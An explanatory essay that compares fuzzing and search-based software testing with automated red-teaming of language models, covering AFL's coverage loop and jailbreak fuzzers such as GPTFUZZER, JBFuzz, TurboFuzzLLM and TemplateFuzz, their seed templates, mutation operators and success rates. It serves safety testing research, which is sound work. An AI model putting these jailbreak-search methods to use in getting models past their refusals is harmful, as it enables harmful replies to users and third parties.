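# Fuzzing and Search-Based Software Testing as Precedents for Automated Red-Teaming of Language Models

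## How fuzzing, search-based testing and automated red-teaming work

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a program generates many inputs, runs the software on them and checks for failures. Programmers have used it since the late 1980s, mostly to find crashes and security holes. Automated red-teaming is a much newer practice that works similarly. A program, often itself a language model, generates inputs to try to make another language model (the target model) behave badly. People who build red-teaming tools have borrowed many terms from software testing, including seeds, mutation, coverage and oracles. These terms have fairly exact meanings in software testing, which may not all carry over to language models.

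### Random characters and Unix utilities

Fuzzing started as a graduate class project in the autumn of 1988. Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, had logged on to an office computer over a telephone line during a thunderstorm. Noise on the line added stray characters to his commands, and he was surprised by how many ordinary Unix programs crashed when given this input. Two students in the course, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So, investigated how common such crashes were.

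Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, tested 88 utility programs on seven versions of Unix (on one version, they tested only the C shell). Their tool, fuzz, printed random characters. They used twelve kinds of input, with or without non-printing characters, with or without the zero byte, and 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 bytes long. A second tool passed the characters to interactive programs, such as text editors, that expect a terminal. Scripts ran every utility and looked for the "core" file that Unix leaves after a crash. A program also failed if it hung, meaning it kept running without output while input was still waiting, or kept printing after the input had ended.

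On the six fully tested systems, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. IBM's AIX 1.1, a released product that had gone through commercial testing, had the lowest failure rate, with 12 of 49 programs failing. Hewlett-Packard workstations running Berkeley Unix had the highest, with 25 of 75. The programs that failed included vi and emacs, the most popular screen editors of the day.

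The team then traced most of the failures to their causes. Writing past the end of an array was among the most common. Another failure came from an input that a tester writing cases by hand would be unlikely to think of, the characters `!o%8f`. The C shell searched its history for a command beginning with `o%8f`, found none, and built an error message containing that text. It passed the message to a printing routine that treats a percent sign as the start of a formatting instruction, so the routine tried to read a number that had not been supplied, and on one system the shell crashed.

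All this relied on a very crude test oracle, which is the means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. Miller and colleagues counted any normal exit as a success, whatever the program had printed. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025) gives the example of a Java compiler that outputs the Gettysburg Address in Latin and still passes because it does not crash. But the rule needs no specification and works on any program.

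Blind random input still makes common utilities fail. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021) repeated the experiment with updated versions of the same simple tools, and 9 of 74 utilities (12%) failed on Linux, 12 of 76 (16%) on MacOS and 15 of 78 (19%) on FreeBSD. The University of Wisconsin-Madison course text gives earlier failure rates of 9% for Linux and 7% for MacOS, so both rates had risen, although the lists of utilities had changed in between.

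*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) tested ten Linux utilities with both classic fuzz and AFL++, a coverage-guided fuzzer of the kind described below. Each utility had a standard version and a version written by AI coding agents. The study found 24 distinct failures, 19 in the standard versions and 5 in the AI-written ones. AFL++ found 17 of the 24 and classic fuzz found 11. Both tools found the same four hangs, but they had no crashes in common. Of the seven crashes that classic fuzz found, three were in `less`, for which the study has no AFL++ results. The other four are evidence that a guided fuzzer can miss crashes that random input triggers, and so a reason to run both tools.

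### Blackbox, greybox and whitebox testing

Miller's method is blackbox testing, in which the tester uses only the program's inputs and outputs. A whitebox tool analyses the code. It can take a condition such as "if the third byte equals 7" and construct an input that sends execution down the other branch. Greybox testing lies in between. The tool adds a few instructions to the program, called instrumentation, that record which parts of the code ran, but it does not analyse what those parts do.

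The choice is mostly about speed. Whitebox analysis can aim each test at a new path through the program, but it takes time, and a blackbox fuzzer may run several orders of magnitude more tests in that time. In *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017) compared the whitebox tool KLEE with their own greybox fuzzer, AFLFast, on KLEE's benchmark programs. KLEE reached six of the nine known errors sooner, but AFLFast found five bugs that KLEE had not exposed within the hour allowed. Neither approach is clearly better, but greybox tools have become more widely used, and according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison text, no fuzzer in common use is whitebox.

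Fuzzers also differ in where their inputs come from. A generation-based fuzzer builds each input from scratch, as Miller's did. A mutation-based fuzzer starts from existing inputs, often valid ones, and alters them. Coverage-guided fuzzing combines mutation with greybox feedback.

### The loop of American Fuzzy Lop

Michal Zalewski released American Fuzzy Lop (AFL, after a breed of rabbit) in November 2013 while working at Google. AFL++ is its maintained successor and works on the same principles. Before testing starts, a special compiler instruments the program, and the user supplies one or more starting inputs, called seeds, which form a queue. The loop then runs like this:

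1. AFL takes an input from the queue. It prefers a subset of small, fast inputs that between them still cover everything the whole queue covers.
2. It makes many altered copies. At first it works systematically, flipping bits one after another, adding or subtracting small integers, and overwriting bytes with values such as 0 or the largest integer. Later it stacks several random edits on one copy, deletes or inserts blocks, and splices two queue entries together.
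3. It runs the program on each copy, with a time limit of about five times the normal running time.
4. During the run, the inserted instructions count the jumps from one block of code to the next.
5. If those counts contain anything new, AFL adds the copy to the queue, where it becomes a seed in its turn. If they contain nothing new, AFL throws the copy away.
6. If the program crashes or overruns its time limit in a way that AFL has not already recorded, AFL saves the input in a separate folder for a person to investigate.

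AFL++ keeps running until someone presses control-C, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's teaching material *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026).

Steps 4 and 5 carry most of the idea, and the tool's own technical notes, AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, spell them out. A basic block is a stretch of code that execution always enters at the top and leaves at the bottom. An edge is a jump from one block to another. The compiler gives every block a random number, and when execution enters a block, the inserted code computes

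index = current block's number XOR (previous block's number shifted right by one bit)

and adds one to the counter at that index in a 64-kilobyte table. XOR combines two numbers bit by bit, and on its own it would give the same result for a jump from A to B as for a jump from B to A. The shift keeps the two apart. Different edges sometimes land on the same counter. With 10,000 branch points this affects about 7% of edges, with 50,000 about 30%, and AFL accepts the loss because a small table is quick to compare.

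Counting blocks would be simpler than counting edges, the jumps from one block to the next, but edges distinguish runs that visit the same blocks in a different order. For example, a run that visits blocks A, B, C, D, E and one that visits A, B, D, C, E cover the same five blocks, but the second contains jumps that the first lacks, such as B to D. According to AFL++'s notes, security bugs tend to come from unexpected transitions like these more often than from merely reaching a new block.

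AFL also records roughly how often each edge ran, using eight ranges, or "buckets": 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. AFL ignores the difference between 47 and 48 passes through a loop, because both counts fall in the same bucket. If a block that had always run once runs twice, its count moves to a new bucket. AFL keeps an input exactly when at least one edge's count falls into a bucket that no earlier run had reached for that edge.

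This rule selects inputs for novelty, whether or not they cause a failure. AFL uses a separate signal, crashes, to decide what to report. When AFL keeps an input, there may be no sign that it is close to a bug.

### Climbing towards a hidden bug

The following program, adapted from one that Böhme and colleagues use, illustrates the benefit. It reads four characters and crashes only if they spell `bad!`.

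```c
int main(void) {
  char s[5] = "";
  fgets(s, 5, stdin);
  if (s[0] == 'b')
    if (s[1] == 'a')
      if (s[2] == 'd')
        if (s[3] == '!')
          abort();
  return 0;
}
```

If exactly one four-byte input crashes a program, blind random testing would need about 4.3 billion attempts on average to find it. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁴ possible inputs.

Now suppose that a fuzzer starts from the seed `good` and makes each new input by replacing the character at one of the four positions, chosen at random, with a random byte. The chance of putting a `b` in the first position is 1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1,024, so `bood` should take about 1,024 attempts on average. The fuzzer keeps `bood`, even though it causes no crash, because it makes the program run the second comparison for the first time, which is a new edge. The steps from there to `baod`, `badd` and `bad!` each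 have the same odds, so all four steps should take about 4,096 attempts, about a million times fewer than blind search.

The fuzzer finds this bug only because it keeps the intermediate inputs. All four characters of `good` have to change, so a fuzzer that made one-character changes and discarded every result would never find it.

4,096 is a best case, because it assumes that the fuzzer always works on the most advanced seed and moves on as soon as it succeeds. AFL cannot determine p. Böhme and colleagues calculate that if it mutates each seed a fixed 65,536 times, it needs about 262,000 inputs. Their AFLFast instead mutates a new seed only a few times and increases the number exponentially each time it selects that seed again. It also holds back seeds whose path through the program other inputs already exercise often. In this example, that brings the total back to about 4,000.

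*Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, runs each method for 30,000 inputs on a Python version of nearly the same program. Starting from `good`, the blackbox fuzzer passed only the first comparison. The greybox fuzzer kept `bo`, `baof` and `bad4u`, which pass one, two and three comparisons, and ended one character short of the crash. The expected number of attempts depends on the mutations in use, and this fuzzer also inserts and deletes characters and applies several edits at once.

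Toy programs make the method look better than it is, but AFL++'s notes also report a test on GNU patch, a real utility that applies a list of changes to a file. The test began with a dummy text file that exercised 163 edges. Blind mutation raised this to 265 over a comparable number of cycles, while keeping inputs that reached new blocks raised it to 1,130, keeping those that reached new edges to 2,070, and using the full rule with buckets to 2,597. The gap was much smaller in a second test, which started from a valid list of changes and switched off the random mutations. Blind mutation then reached 1,409 edges and the full rule 2,040. Part of the feedback's benefit seems to come from discovering a file format that a good seed already contains. These are the tool's own figures for a single program, in a document marked "rather outdated", so the ordering is more reliable than the exact ratios.

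Coverage guidance works where partial progress towards a bug makes new code run, and that depends partly on how the program is written. If the program checked all four bytes in one comparison instead of four, `bood` and `badd` would follow the same edges as `good`, so the fuzzer would keep neither and would be back to blind search. Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues call such places roadblocks in *AFL++* and describe a remedy that rewrites a long comparison as a chain of one-byte comparisons before testing begins.

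### Search-based testing, and the other kind of mutation

Search-based software testing treats finding a test as an optimisation problem. The tester picks a goal, such as reaching a particular line of code, and defines a fitness function, a numerical score for how close an input came to that goal. A search algorithm then varies inputs to raise the score. For example, if the line runs only when `x == 1000`, AFL's edge map records the values 990 and 5 identically, but a fitness function based on distance from 1,000 scores 990 much higher. Coverage-guided fuzzing is similar, but it favours inputs that produce new coverage rather than those that come closer to a chosen target.

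Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes copies of the program, plants one small fault in each, and runs the suite on every copy. The suite detects a fault if a test that passed on the original program fails on the copy. Its mutation score is the share of planted faults it detects. In the ten-line program above, the tool might replace the `'b'` in the first comparison with `'c'`. A suite whose only input is `good` gives the same result on both versions, so it misses this fault and may well miss a real mistake in the same line.

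"Mutation" has two largely unrelated meanings. In fuzzing, testers mutate a program's input to try to make the program fail. In mutation testing, they change the program itself and run the existing tests, which are inadequate if none of them fail. Red-teaming papers mostly use the fuzzing sense. For example, GPTFUZZER, a red-teaming tool modelled on AFL, mutates prompts and leaves the target model unchanged.

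### The red-teaming loop

The basic loop of automated red-teaming goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). In that paper, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model write questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot and used a trained classifier to pick out the offensive replies.

In each round, an attacker produces a prompt x, the target model produces a reply y, and a judge r(x, y), which serves as the test oracle, scores the pair, in this case by the probability that the reply is offensive. Perez and colleagues made the method blackbox so that it would work on models whose internals the tester cannot inspect.

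The simplest form of the loop has no feedback. The attacker model generated half a million questions from a one-line instruction, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew replies that the classifier marked as offensive. This resembles Miller's experiment, with a language model in place of the random character generator. The two failure rates are not comparable, because Miller's 25–33% is the share of programs that failed on at least one input, while the 3.7% is the share of inputs that made one model fail.

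The inputs also differ. Miller wanted random noise, while Perez and colleagues wanted fluent questions because they reasoned that failures on natural language, unlike those on nonsense strings, represent what users may run into.

They also tried versions with feedback, which resemble AFL only in part. In one version, the attacker's instruction included five earlier questions as examples. The program drew each example with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the judge's score for that question and T is 0.1, so a question that scored 0.9 was e⁸, or roughly 3,000, times as likely to be drawn as one that scored 0.1. The examples shape new questions much as seeds shape new inputs in AFL. But the judge's score determines which examples are likely to be drawn, so the oracle both guides the search and reports the results, while AFL keeps those two jobs separate. Perez and colleagues also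 trained the attacker by reinforcement learning to raise the score. Over 40% of its questions then drew offensive replies, but the questions had become repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible".

An edge map would not obviously help, because a language model performs nearly the same sequence of operations on a harmful prompt as on a harmless one. Ordinary code coverage would therefore record no nested conditions that a kept input could get through one at a time. Coverage-guided red-teaming has to count something else. This is the most awkward pairing in the table below, but others also need checking.

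| Part of the fuzzing loop | Supposed counterpart in red-teaming | Question the pairing raises |
|---|---|---|
| Program under test, which usually behaves the same way on the same input | Target model, which may reply differently each time | Does one reply settle whether a prompt fails? |
| Seed corpus | Collection of starting prompts | How much of the success comes from the seeds and how much from the search? |
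| Mutation operator, such as a bit flip | Rule or language model that rewrites a prompt | Does the new prompt still test the same thing? |
| Edge map with hit-count buckets | Neuron activity inside the model, or a list of topics and harm categories | Does higher coverage lead to more failures found? |
| Rule that keeps any input with new coverage | Rule that keeps prompts with high scores, or prompts unlike earlier ones | What should the search reward? |
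| Crash or hang as the oracle | Judge | How often is the judge wrong, and does the search drift towards its errors? |
| Distinct bug, traced to a line of code | Group of similar bad replies | When are two failures the same failure? |
| Planted fault in a program | Bad behaviour trained into a model on purpose | Do tools that find planted faults also find natural ones? |
| Decision to stop when new paths become rare | Fixed budget of prompts | What follows from a long run without a failure? |

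## Starting inputs and mutation operators

GPTFUZZER borrows more openly from AFL than any other tool for red-teaming language models. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) built it to automate the writing of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. People were then writing these by hand, and many were templates that set up a scenario and left a gap for any question. GPTFUZZER mutates the template and leaves the question unchanged.

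The seeds are 77 templates that people had written and posted online. Yu and colleagues left out templates that suited only one question, and condensed templates meant for several turns into a single message. They took 100 questions from two public datasets, on subjects such as illegal acts and discrimination. The loop runs like this:

1. GPTFUZZER selects a template from the pool.
2. It asks a language model (ChatGPT, in these experiments) to rewrite the template, following one of five instructions.
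3. It puts a question into the gap and sends the result to the target model.
4. A judge, here a small trained classifier, labels the reply as a jailbreak or a refusal.
5. If the reply is a jailbreak, the new template joins the pool. If not, GPTFUZZER throws the template away.

The tool can work on one question at a time and stop at the first success. It can also try every new template on all 100 questions, which takes 100 queries per template. The template's reward is then the share of questions on which it succeeded, and the tool adds any template with a reward above zero to the pool.

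### Keeping only what succeeds

In step 5, GPTFUZZER keeps a template only if it has already succeeded, whereas AFL keeps inputs for their novelty. This difference matters more than any of the similarities. In the four-character example from the previous section, GPTFUZZER's rule would throw away `bood`, `baod` and `badd`, and the search would never get past the first letter. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the work, states that the tool has no guidance from code coverage or crashes.

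Using 100 questions partly substitutes for coverage. A template that works on three questions can lead to one that works on sixty, so the easier questions provide some of the intermediate steps that the nested comparisons provided for AFL. But this helps only if some template already works on at least one question. If the model refuses everything, every reward is zero and the search has no signal to guide it.

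Even that substitute is absent when a run targets a single question. The run ends at the first success, and only successes join the pool, so the pool never grows. The published algorithm does not carry templates over from one question to the next, so every prompt in such a run is exactly one rewrite away from a human-written template. The run therefore samples repeatedly around the seeds, which is closer to blind mutation than to AFL's loop.

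### Choosing the next seed

Choosing which template to mutate next is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and each coin spent on learning about a new machine is a coin not spent on the best machine so far. A standard solution is the upper confidence bound, or UCB, which GPTFUZZER offers in this form:

score = r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

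Here r̄ is the template's average reward so far, n is the number of times GPTFUZZER has selected it, N is the total number of iterations and c is a constant. GPTFUZZER next selects the template with the highest score. The square root term raises the scores of templates that have been selected only a few times.

Suppose N is 100 and c is 1. Template A has an average reward of 0.5 after 40 tries, so it scores 0.5 + √(9.21/41), or about 0.97. Template B has an average reward of only 0.2, but it has been tried only 4 times, so it scores 0.2 + √(9.21/5), or about 1.56. GPTFUZZER picks B, because four tries are not much evidence that B is bad. If B's average stayed at 0.2 and no other template scored higher, B would get eleven more tries before A overtook it.

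Yu and colleagues worried that UCB would still spend too long on one family of templates, so they built a variant of Monte Carlo tree search called MCTS-Explore. The tree places each template below the one it came from. The search starts at the root and moves to the highest-scoring child at each level, normally until it reaches a template with no children. MCTS-Explore adds a 10% chance of stopping at each level, so that the search continues to select older templates. It also subtracts 0.1 from a successful mutant's reward for every node on the path, down to a minimum of 0.2. A mutant that succeeds on 60 of 100 questions therefore receives a reward of 0.3 after a three-node path and 0.2 after a five-node path.

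To compare the rules, Yu and colleagues gave each one 50,000 queries against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model from 2023, and measured the share of questions on which the best resulting template succeeded. Taking templates in turn, as AFL's queue does, reached 29%, random choice 37%, UCB 55% and MCTS-Explore 60%. In the 2024 version, they averaged five runs and got 29%, 34%, 54% and 58% for the same rules in the same order, with 50% for ordinary tree search. The standard deviation for the full tool was three points, so the improvement from random choice to UCB is convincing, but the four-point difference between UCB and MCTS-Explore is much less so.

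The selection rule matters less when most templates already work. *JBFuzz* (Gohil, 2025) compared five rules on GPT-3.5, using a later fuzzer with new seeds. Random choice and three of the other rules eventually jailbroke the model on all 100 questions. With random choice, 67% of attempts succeeded, compared with 84% when templates with more past successes were more likely to be chosen and 90% with a bandit algorithm called EXP3.

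Gohil also counts the iterations each rule took to break every question. Four rules broke all 100 questions, taking between 435 and 624 iterations. These counts are mostly luck, because JBFuzz draws a question at random each time, including questions it has already broken. Even if every attempt succeeded, it would need 519 draws on average to reach all 100 questions, with a standard deviation of about 126.

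### How much the seeds contribute

Seeds for AFL are usually ordinary valid files, while GPTFUZZER's seeds are already attacks. Yu and colleagues tested all 77 seed templates, without any fuzzing, on all 100 questions. On ChatGPT and on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, the best single template succeeded on 99 questions, so fuzzing could add almost nothing. Llama-2-7B-Chat was much harder to attack: the best template succeeded on 20 questions, the 77 templates between them succeeded on only 54, and 47 of the templates never worked.

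GPTFUZZER then fuzzed Llama-2-7B-Chat from four starting pools. In one experiment, it attacked the 46 unbroken questions one at a time, with up to 500 queries each. In the other, it attacked all 100 questions together, with up to 50,000 queries in total.

| Starting templates | Questions broken, of 46 | Average queries per question | Success of best template on all 100 questions | Success of best five templates together |
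|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The 5 most successful | 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

In the one-at-a-time experiment, the same operators needed 22 queries per question with the best seeds and 359 with the worst. The figure of 22 excludes the 77 × 100 = 7,700 queries used to find the best seeds. Spread over 46 questions, those add 167 queries per question and bring the total to about 190, slightly more than using all 77 templates without a filter. Filtering saves queries only if the tester reuses the five selected templates on many more questions.

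With 50,000 queries, the starting pool mattered much less. Even the 47 useless templates had descendants that did nearly as well as the rest. On ChatGPT, only three templates had failed on every question, and fuzzing from those three produced a template that succeeded on all 100. A few rewrites can evidently turn a failing template into one that works. This is a good argument for keeping inputs that have not yet caused a failure, as AFL does, but GPTFUZZER discards every such mutant.

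Feedback does seem to help when there are many questions. As a baseline, Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the best human template five times with no feedback from the target. The rewrites did about as well as the human templates, with success rates under 20% on the Llama 2 models. The best five fuzzed templates, which GPTFUZZER had developed against three smaller models at once, reached about 80% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with new questions, over 90% on Claude 2, and over 60% on GPT-4 and Bard. Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the comparisons between seeds, operators and selection rules are more likely to remain useful than the percentages.

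Jailbreak seeds also stop working over time, because developers can train a model to refuse a template once it is public. AFL has less of this problem, since a valid image file stays valid. Gohil shows a well-known template that worked on a version of GPT-3.5 but failed on GPT-4o. For JBFuzz, he had ChatGPT write new templates that kept the themes of the most successful old ones but changed the story and wording.

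With these seeds, JBFuzz jailbroke eight of nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0, on all 100 questions, and Llama 2 on 91. On the two Gemini models, at least 95% of individual attempts succeeded. At that rate little search is needed, and JBFuzz does very little, since its published algorithm adjusts the odds of selecting each seed but never adds mutants to the pool.

Gohil reports that JBFuzz needs 3.8 queries per question on GPT-3.5, against 225 for LLM-Fuzzer. The tools differ in their seeds, operators and judges, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of them. Yu and colleagues also deliberately made their task hard by choosing 100 questions on which none of their seeds had succeeded. The new seeds probably explain a large part of the gap, but confirming this would require running the old seeds through JBFuzz.

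Auditing tools use the word "seed" more loosely. Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, starts from "seed instructions", which are more like test plans than like seeds in AFL. Each describes in plain language a situation to explore or a behaviour to look for. An auditor model turns the instruction into a conversation with the target, and a judge model scores the transcript. Within a conversation, the auditor chooses each step based on the target's replies, and it can go back and try a different approach. But in that first release, the judge's scores did not drive an automatic search over instructions. Researchers read the transcripts and revised the instructions themselves.

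### Editing bytes and editing prose

AFL's bit flips, small additions and splices suit binary files because they leave most of the file intact. The program therefore gets about as far as it did with the parent input before it encounters a slight difference.

In text, however, the number of characters changed is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Flipping a single bit in the word "cat" can produce "bat", which changes the subject, "Cat", which changes almost nothing, or "aat", which is not a word. Inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its meaning, while a good paraphrase may change nearly every word and keep the meaning. A small change to text therefore has to be one that changes its meaning only slightly.

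Yu et al. and Gohil argue that AFL-style edits would turn a prompt into nonsense and draw useless replies. They offer this as a reason for their designs, not as an experimental result, and one of Gohil's experiments suggests that models tolerate fairly rough editing. Gohil's tool, JBFuzz, replaces each word, with probability p, by a synonym of the same part of speech. On GPT-3.5, 89% of attempts succeeded when p was 0.25, and 79% succeeded when p was 1 and JBFuzz tried to replace every word.

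GPTFUZZER instead uses a language model to do the rewriting, with enough randomness that the same instruction gives different results each time. The table lists its five operators. For each, it gives the best template's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat when only that operator was used (2023 experiments) and when only the other four were used (2024 experiments).

| Operator | What the language model does | Operator alone | Other four only |
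|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | Writes a new template in the same style with different content | 37% | 54% |
| Crossover | Blends two templates into one | 47% | 52% |
| Expand | Adds new material at the beginning | 39% | 51% |
| Shorten | Condenses the template | 23% | 55% |
| Rephrase | Rewords each sentence and keeps the meaning | 32% | 56% |
| All five together | | 60% | 58% |

Crossover, the operator most similar to AFL's splicing, performed best when used alone. Removing any one operator lowered results by two to six points, and with a standard deviation of three, the losses from dropping "shorten" and "rephrase" could easily be noise. These two operators also stay closest to the original meaning, so at least for jailbreak templates, edits that preserve meaning seem to have contributed less than those that change it more.

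Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon found GPTFUZZER's set of operators too narrow and extended it in *TurboFuzzLLM*. One new operator, which has no equivalent among bit flips and splices, gives the rewriting model an original template and a highly successful descendant. The model has to infer the change and apply it to a different template, which can transfer a series of successful edits in one step. In tests on GPT-4o, the full tool succeeded on 98% of 200 questions, compared with 61% when this operator was removed.

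### When a rewrite changes the question

AFL doesn't have to preserve an input's meaning, because a crash counts as a failure whatever input caused it. In red-teaming, a reply counts as a failure only in relation to a harmful request. Suppose a tool rewrites "How do burglars open locked doors?" as "How do people open locked doors?" and then as "How does a door lock work?" Each step looks like a fair paraphrase, but a helpful answer to the last question is not a failure.

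Repeated rewriting makes a prompt more likely to lose its original intent. If each rewrite had a 95% chance of preserving the intent, independently of the others, only about 60% of prompts would still have it after ten rounds. The 95% figure is illustrative, and the true rate will depend on the operator and the rewriting model, so testers would need to measure it for each tool.

GPTFUZZER avoids most of the problem by inserting the original question after the template has been mutated, so the request stays fixed however much the scenario changes. But the question then appears word for word in every prompt, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a simple keyword filter could catch it. Their templates also tend to share phrases and structures with the human-written seeds, which makes it hard to find new kinds of attack.

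Other tools mutate the request itself. An early example, *JADE* (Zhang, Pan and Yang, 2023), makes seed questions grammatically more complex until models stop refusing them. Lingfuzz, a more recent fuzzer from *Red Teaming LLMs via Linguistic-Aware Fuzzing* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues), changes both words and sentence structure while trying to keep the harmful intent, then mutates the results again. Repeated mutation gives it the multi-step search that JBFuzz lacks, but also makes it the most exposed to drift.

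Across five commercial models and one open model, Lingfuzz caused failures in 71.0% of cases on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, compared with 63.8% for the next-best method. The conference abstract of the same work, *Red Teaming LLMs via Linguistic Aware Fuzzing* (2026), reports 81.3% on three GPT models. Lingfuzz's prompts were also almost three times as diverse as earlier ones on self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the texts in a set share. But part of that diversity could come from prompts that have drifted from the original request, which will also share fewer words with one another.

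*TemplateFuzz* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) mutates the fixed frame in which a chat model receives every conversation. This frame, confusingly also called a chat template, marks who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends. The question and the story around it stay the same. The only seed is the developer's default frame, and five operators alter the system instructions, the earlier turns, the speaker labels, the boundary markers and the cue that starts the model's reply.

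A damaged frame can make the model produce incoherent text, so Shen and colleagues test each mutated frame on ordinary multiple-choice questions as well as harmful ones. They expand the search only from frames that have above-average attack success and barely reduce accuracy. On Llama-2-7B, the best frame succeeded on 95.6% of harmful questions and left accuracy almost unchanged. Success fell to between 27% and 60% with a single mutation operator, and to 74% when random selection replaced the guided search. An earlier method that deleted or replaced the frame had reduced one Llama 3 model's accuracy by 30%.

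This accuracy check is a sensible way to handle drift, and other tools could copy it. TemplateFuzz itself has a narrower use because the tester must control the frame, as people who download a model do. On five commercial models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both since superseded), Shen and colleagues could only imitate an altered frame inside an ordinary prompt, but this still succeeded 80% to 100% of the time.

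### What each test costs

AFL can work with a low chance of success per test because its tests run so quickly. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that AFL++ can run a program more than 3,000 times a second. In JBFuzz's quickest reported run on GPT-3.5, 380 attempts took 584 seconds, or about 1.5 seconds each. At these speeds, the 4,096 attempts that lead to `bad!` in the previous section's example would take AFL++ under a second and a half and JBFuzz an hour and three-quarters. Blind search for the same input would take about 17 days at AFL++'s speed and more than 200 years at JBFuzz's.

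An operator that helps once in a million tries is therefore good enough for AFL but useless against a language model. Careful rewriting is practical against a language model but too slow for AFL. Gohil measured a language model producing 0.84 mutants a second, and AFL++ could run about 3,600 tests in the roughly 1.2 seconds each mutant took.

Lu and colleagues used language models to propose mutations inside AFL++. They ran the model separately so that AFL++ could continue with its own mutations when no suggestion was ready. With Llama 3.3, about 35% of requests to the model timed out. After four hours, the hybrid had covered 40% of branches in a font library, compared with 39% for plain AFL++. In a text-layout library, the hybrid had covered 44% and plain AFL++ 63%.

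In red-teaming, the target is so slow that the mutator's speed matters little. JBFuzz's synonym replacement produces 389 mutants a second, 463 times as many as a language model does, but JBFuzz spends an average of 94% of its running time waiting for the target. By Gohil's figures, going back to a language model would add 1.2 seconds to a 1.5-second attempt on GPT-3.5, so the run would take about 1.8 times as long. On a slower target, the proportional increase would be smaller. Rewriting by a model is worthwhile if it nearly doubles the success rate per attempt, so a tester should weigh an operator's success rate against the total running time and not judge it by speed alone.

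Cost also matters, although it was small in these experiments. Yu and colleagues estimated that breaking one of their difficult questions cost 5 to 6 cents at GPT-3.5 prices.

The better way to save queries is to send the target fewer prompts that are likely to fail. Goel and colleagues gave each tool 4,000 queries for 200 questions. GPTFUZZER tries every template on every question, so it ran out of queries after about 20 templates and succeeded on only 28% of the questions against GPT-4o. TurboFuzzLLM drops a template once it has failed on a tenth of the questions in a row, so a useless template uses 20 queries instead of 200. Without this early exit, TurboFuzzLLM's success rate fell from 98% to 31%. Removing all five of its new operators lowered the rate less, to 54%, and removing its new selection rules lowered it to 76%.

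The early exit's contribution is probably a little overstated. TurboFuzzLLM also has a warm-up stage that tries the original templates before any mutation. When Goel and colleagues removed both the warm-up and the early exit, success was 42%, higher than when they removed only the early exit. A likely reason is that a warm-up with no early exit uses most of the budget on unmutated templates.

How much such query savings matter depends on whether the tester limits templates or queries. Shen and colleagues compared GPTFUZZER and TurboFuzzLLM on twelve open models, giving each tool 100 templates and trying every template on 520 questions. An early exit helps little in that setup. GPTFUZZER's best five templates averaged about 89% success and TurboFuzzLLM's about 84%. When they instead limited both tools to 50 queries per question on Llama-2-7B, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 20 of 50 questions and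 GPTFUZZER on 8.

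## Fitness functions and the search for diverse failures

Unlike AFL and GPTFUZZER, search-based software testing measures how close a failed attempt came to succeeding, using rules simple enough to work through by hand.

### Scoring a near miss

Suppose a tester needs an input that reaches `target()` in this function:

```c
void check(int x, int y) {
  if (y > 0)
    if (x == 4242)
      target();
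}
```

If `y` is 1, only the comparison with 4242 matters. A random 32-bit value of `x` has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing it. Until one does, coverage can't show whether the search is getting closer, because `x` values of 0, 4,000 and 4,241 all take the same path.

Branch distance measures how far a condition was from going the way the tester wants. For `x == 4242` it is |x − 4242|, which is 4,242 when `x` is 0 and 1 when `x` is 4,241. To reduce this distance, a search could start at 0 and add 1, then 2, then 4, doubling the step while the distance falls and resetting it to 1 when it doesn't. It would reach 4,095 on the 12th run, overshoot on the 13th, and hit 4,242 on the 32nd.

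Branch distance applies only to a condition that the program actually evaluated. If `y` is −5, execution turns away at the first condition and never compares `x` with anything. Testers therefore add the approach level, which is the number of further conditions that lay between the point where execution turned away and the target. Saarland University's *Project 4 Search Based Testing*, a set of course slides, gives the standard formula:

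fitness = approach level + normalised branch distance

A common way to normalise a distance d is d/(d + 1), which is always below 1, so a run that gets one condition further always scores better than one that does not. Lower scores are better here, and a search that maximises fitness can reverse the sign.

| Input | Approach level | Branch distance | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = −5, x = 4242 | 1 | 6 | 1.857 |
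| y = 1, x = 0 | 0 | 4,242 | 0.9998 |
| y = 1, x = 4000 | 0 | 242 | 0.9959 |
| y = 1, x = 4241 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| y = 1, x = 4242 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(When `y > 0` fails, the usual distance is 1 − y.) The input in the top row already has the right `x` but gets no credit for it, because the program never checked `x`.

Search-based test generation is older than fuzzing. Slides on the EvoSuite website trace it to a 1976 paper by Webb Miller and David Spooner on generating floating-point test data. *Search-based Software Test Data Generation* (McMinn, 2004), the field's founding survey, describes the main task as turning a test criterion into a function that can compare candidates.

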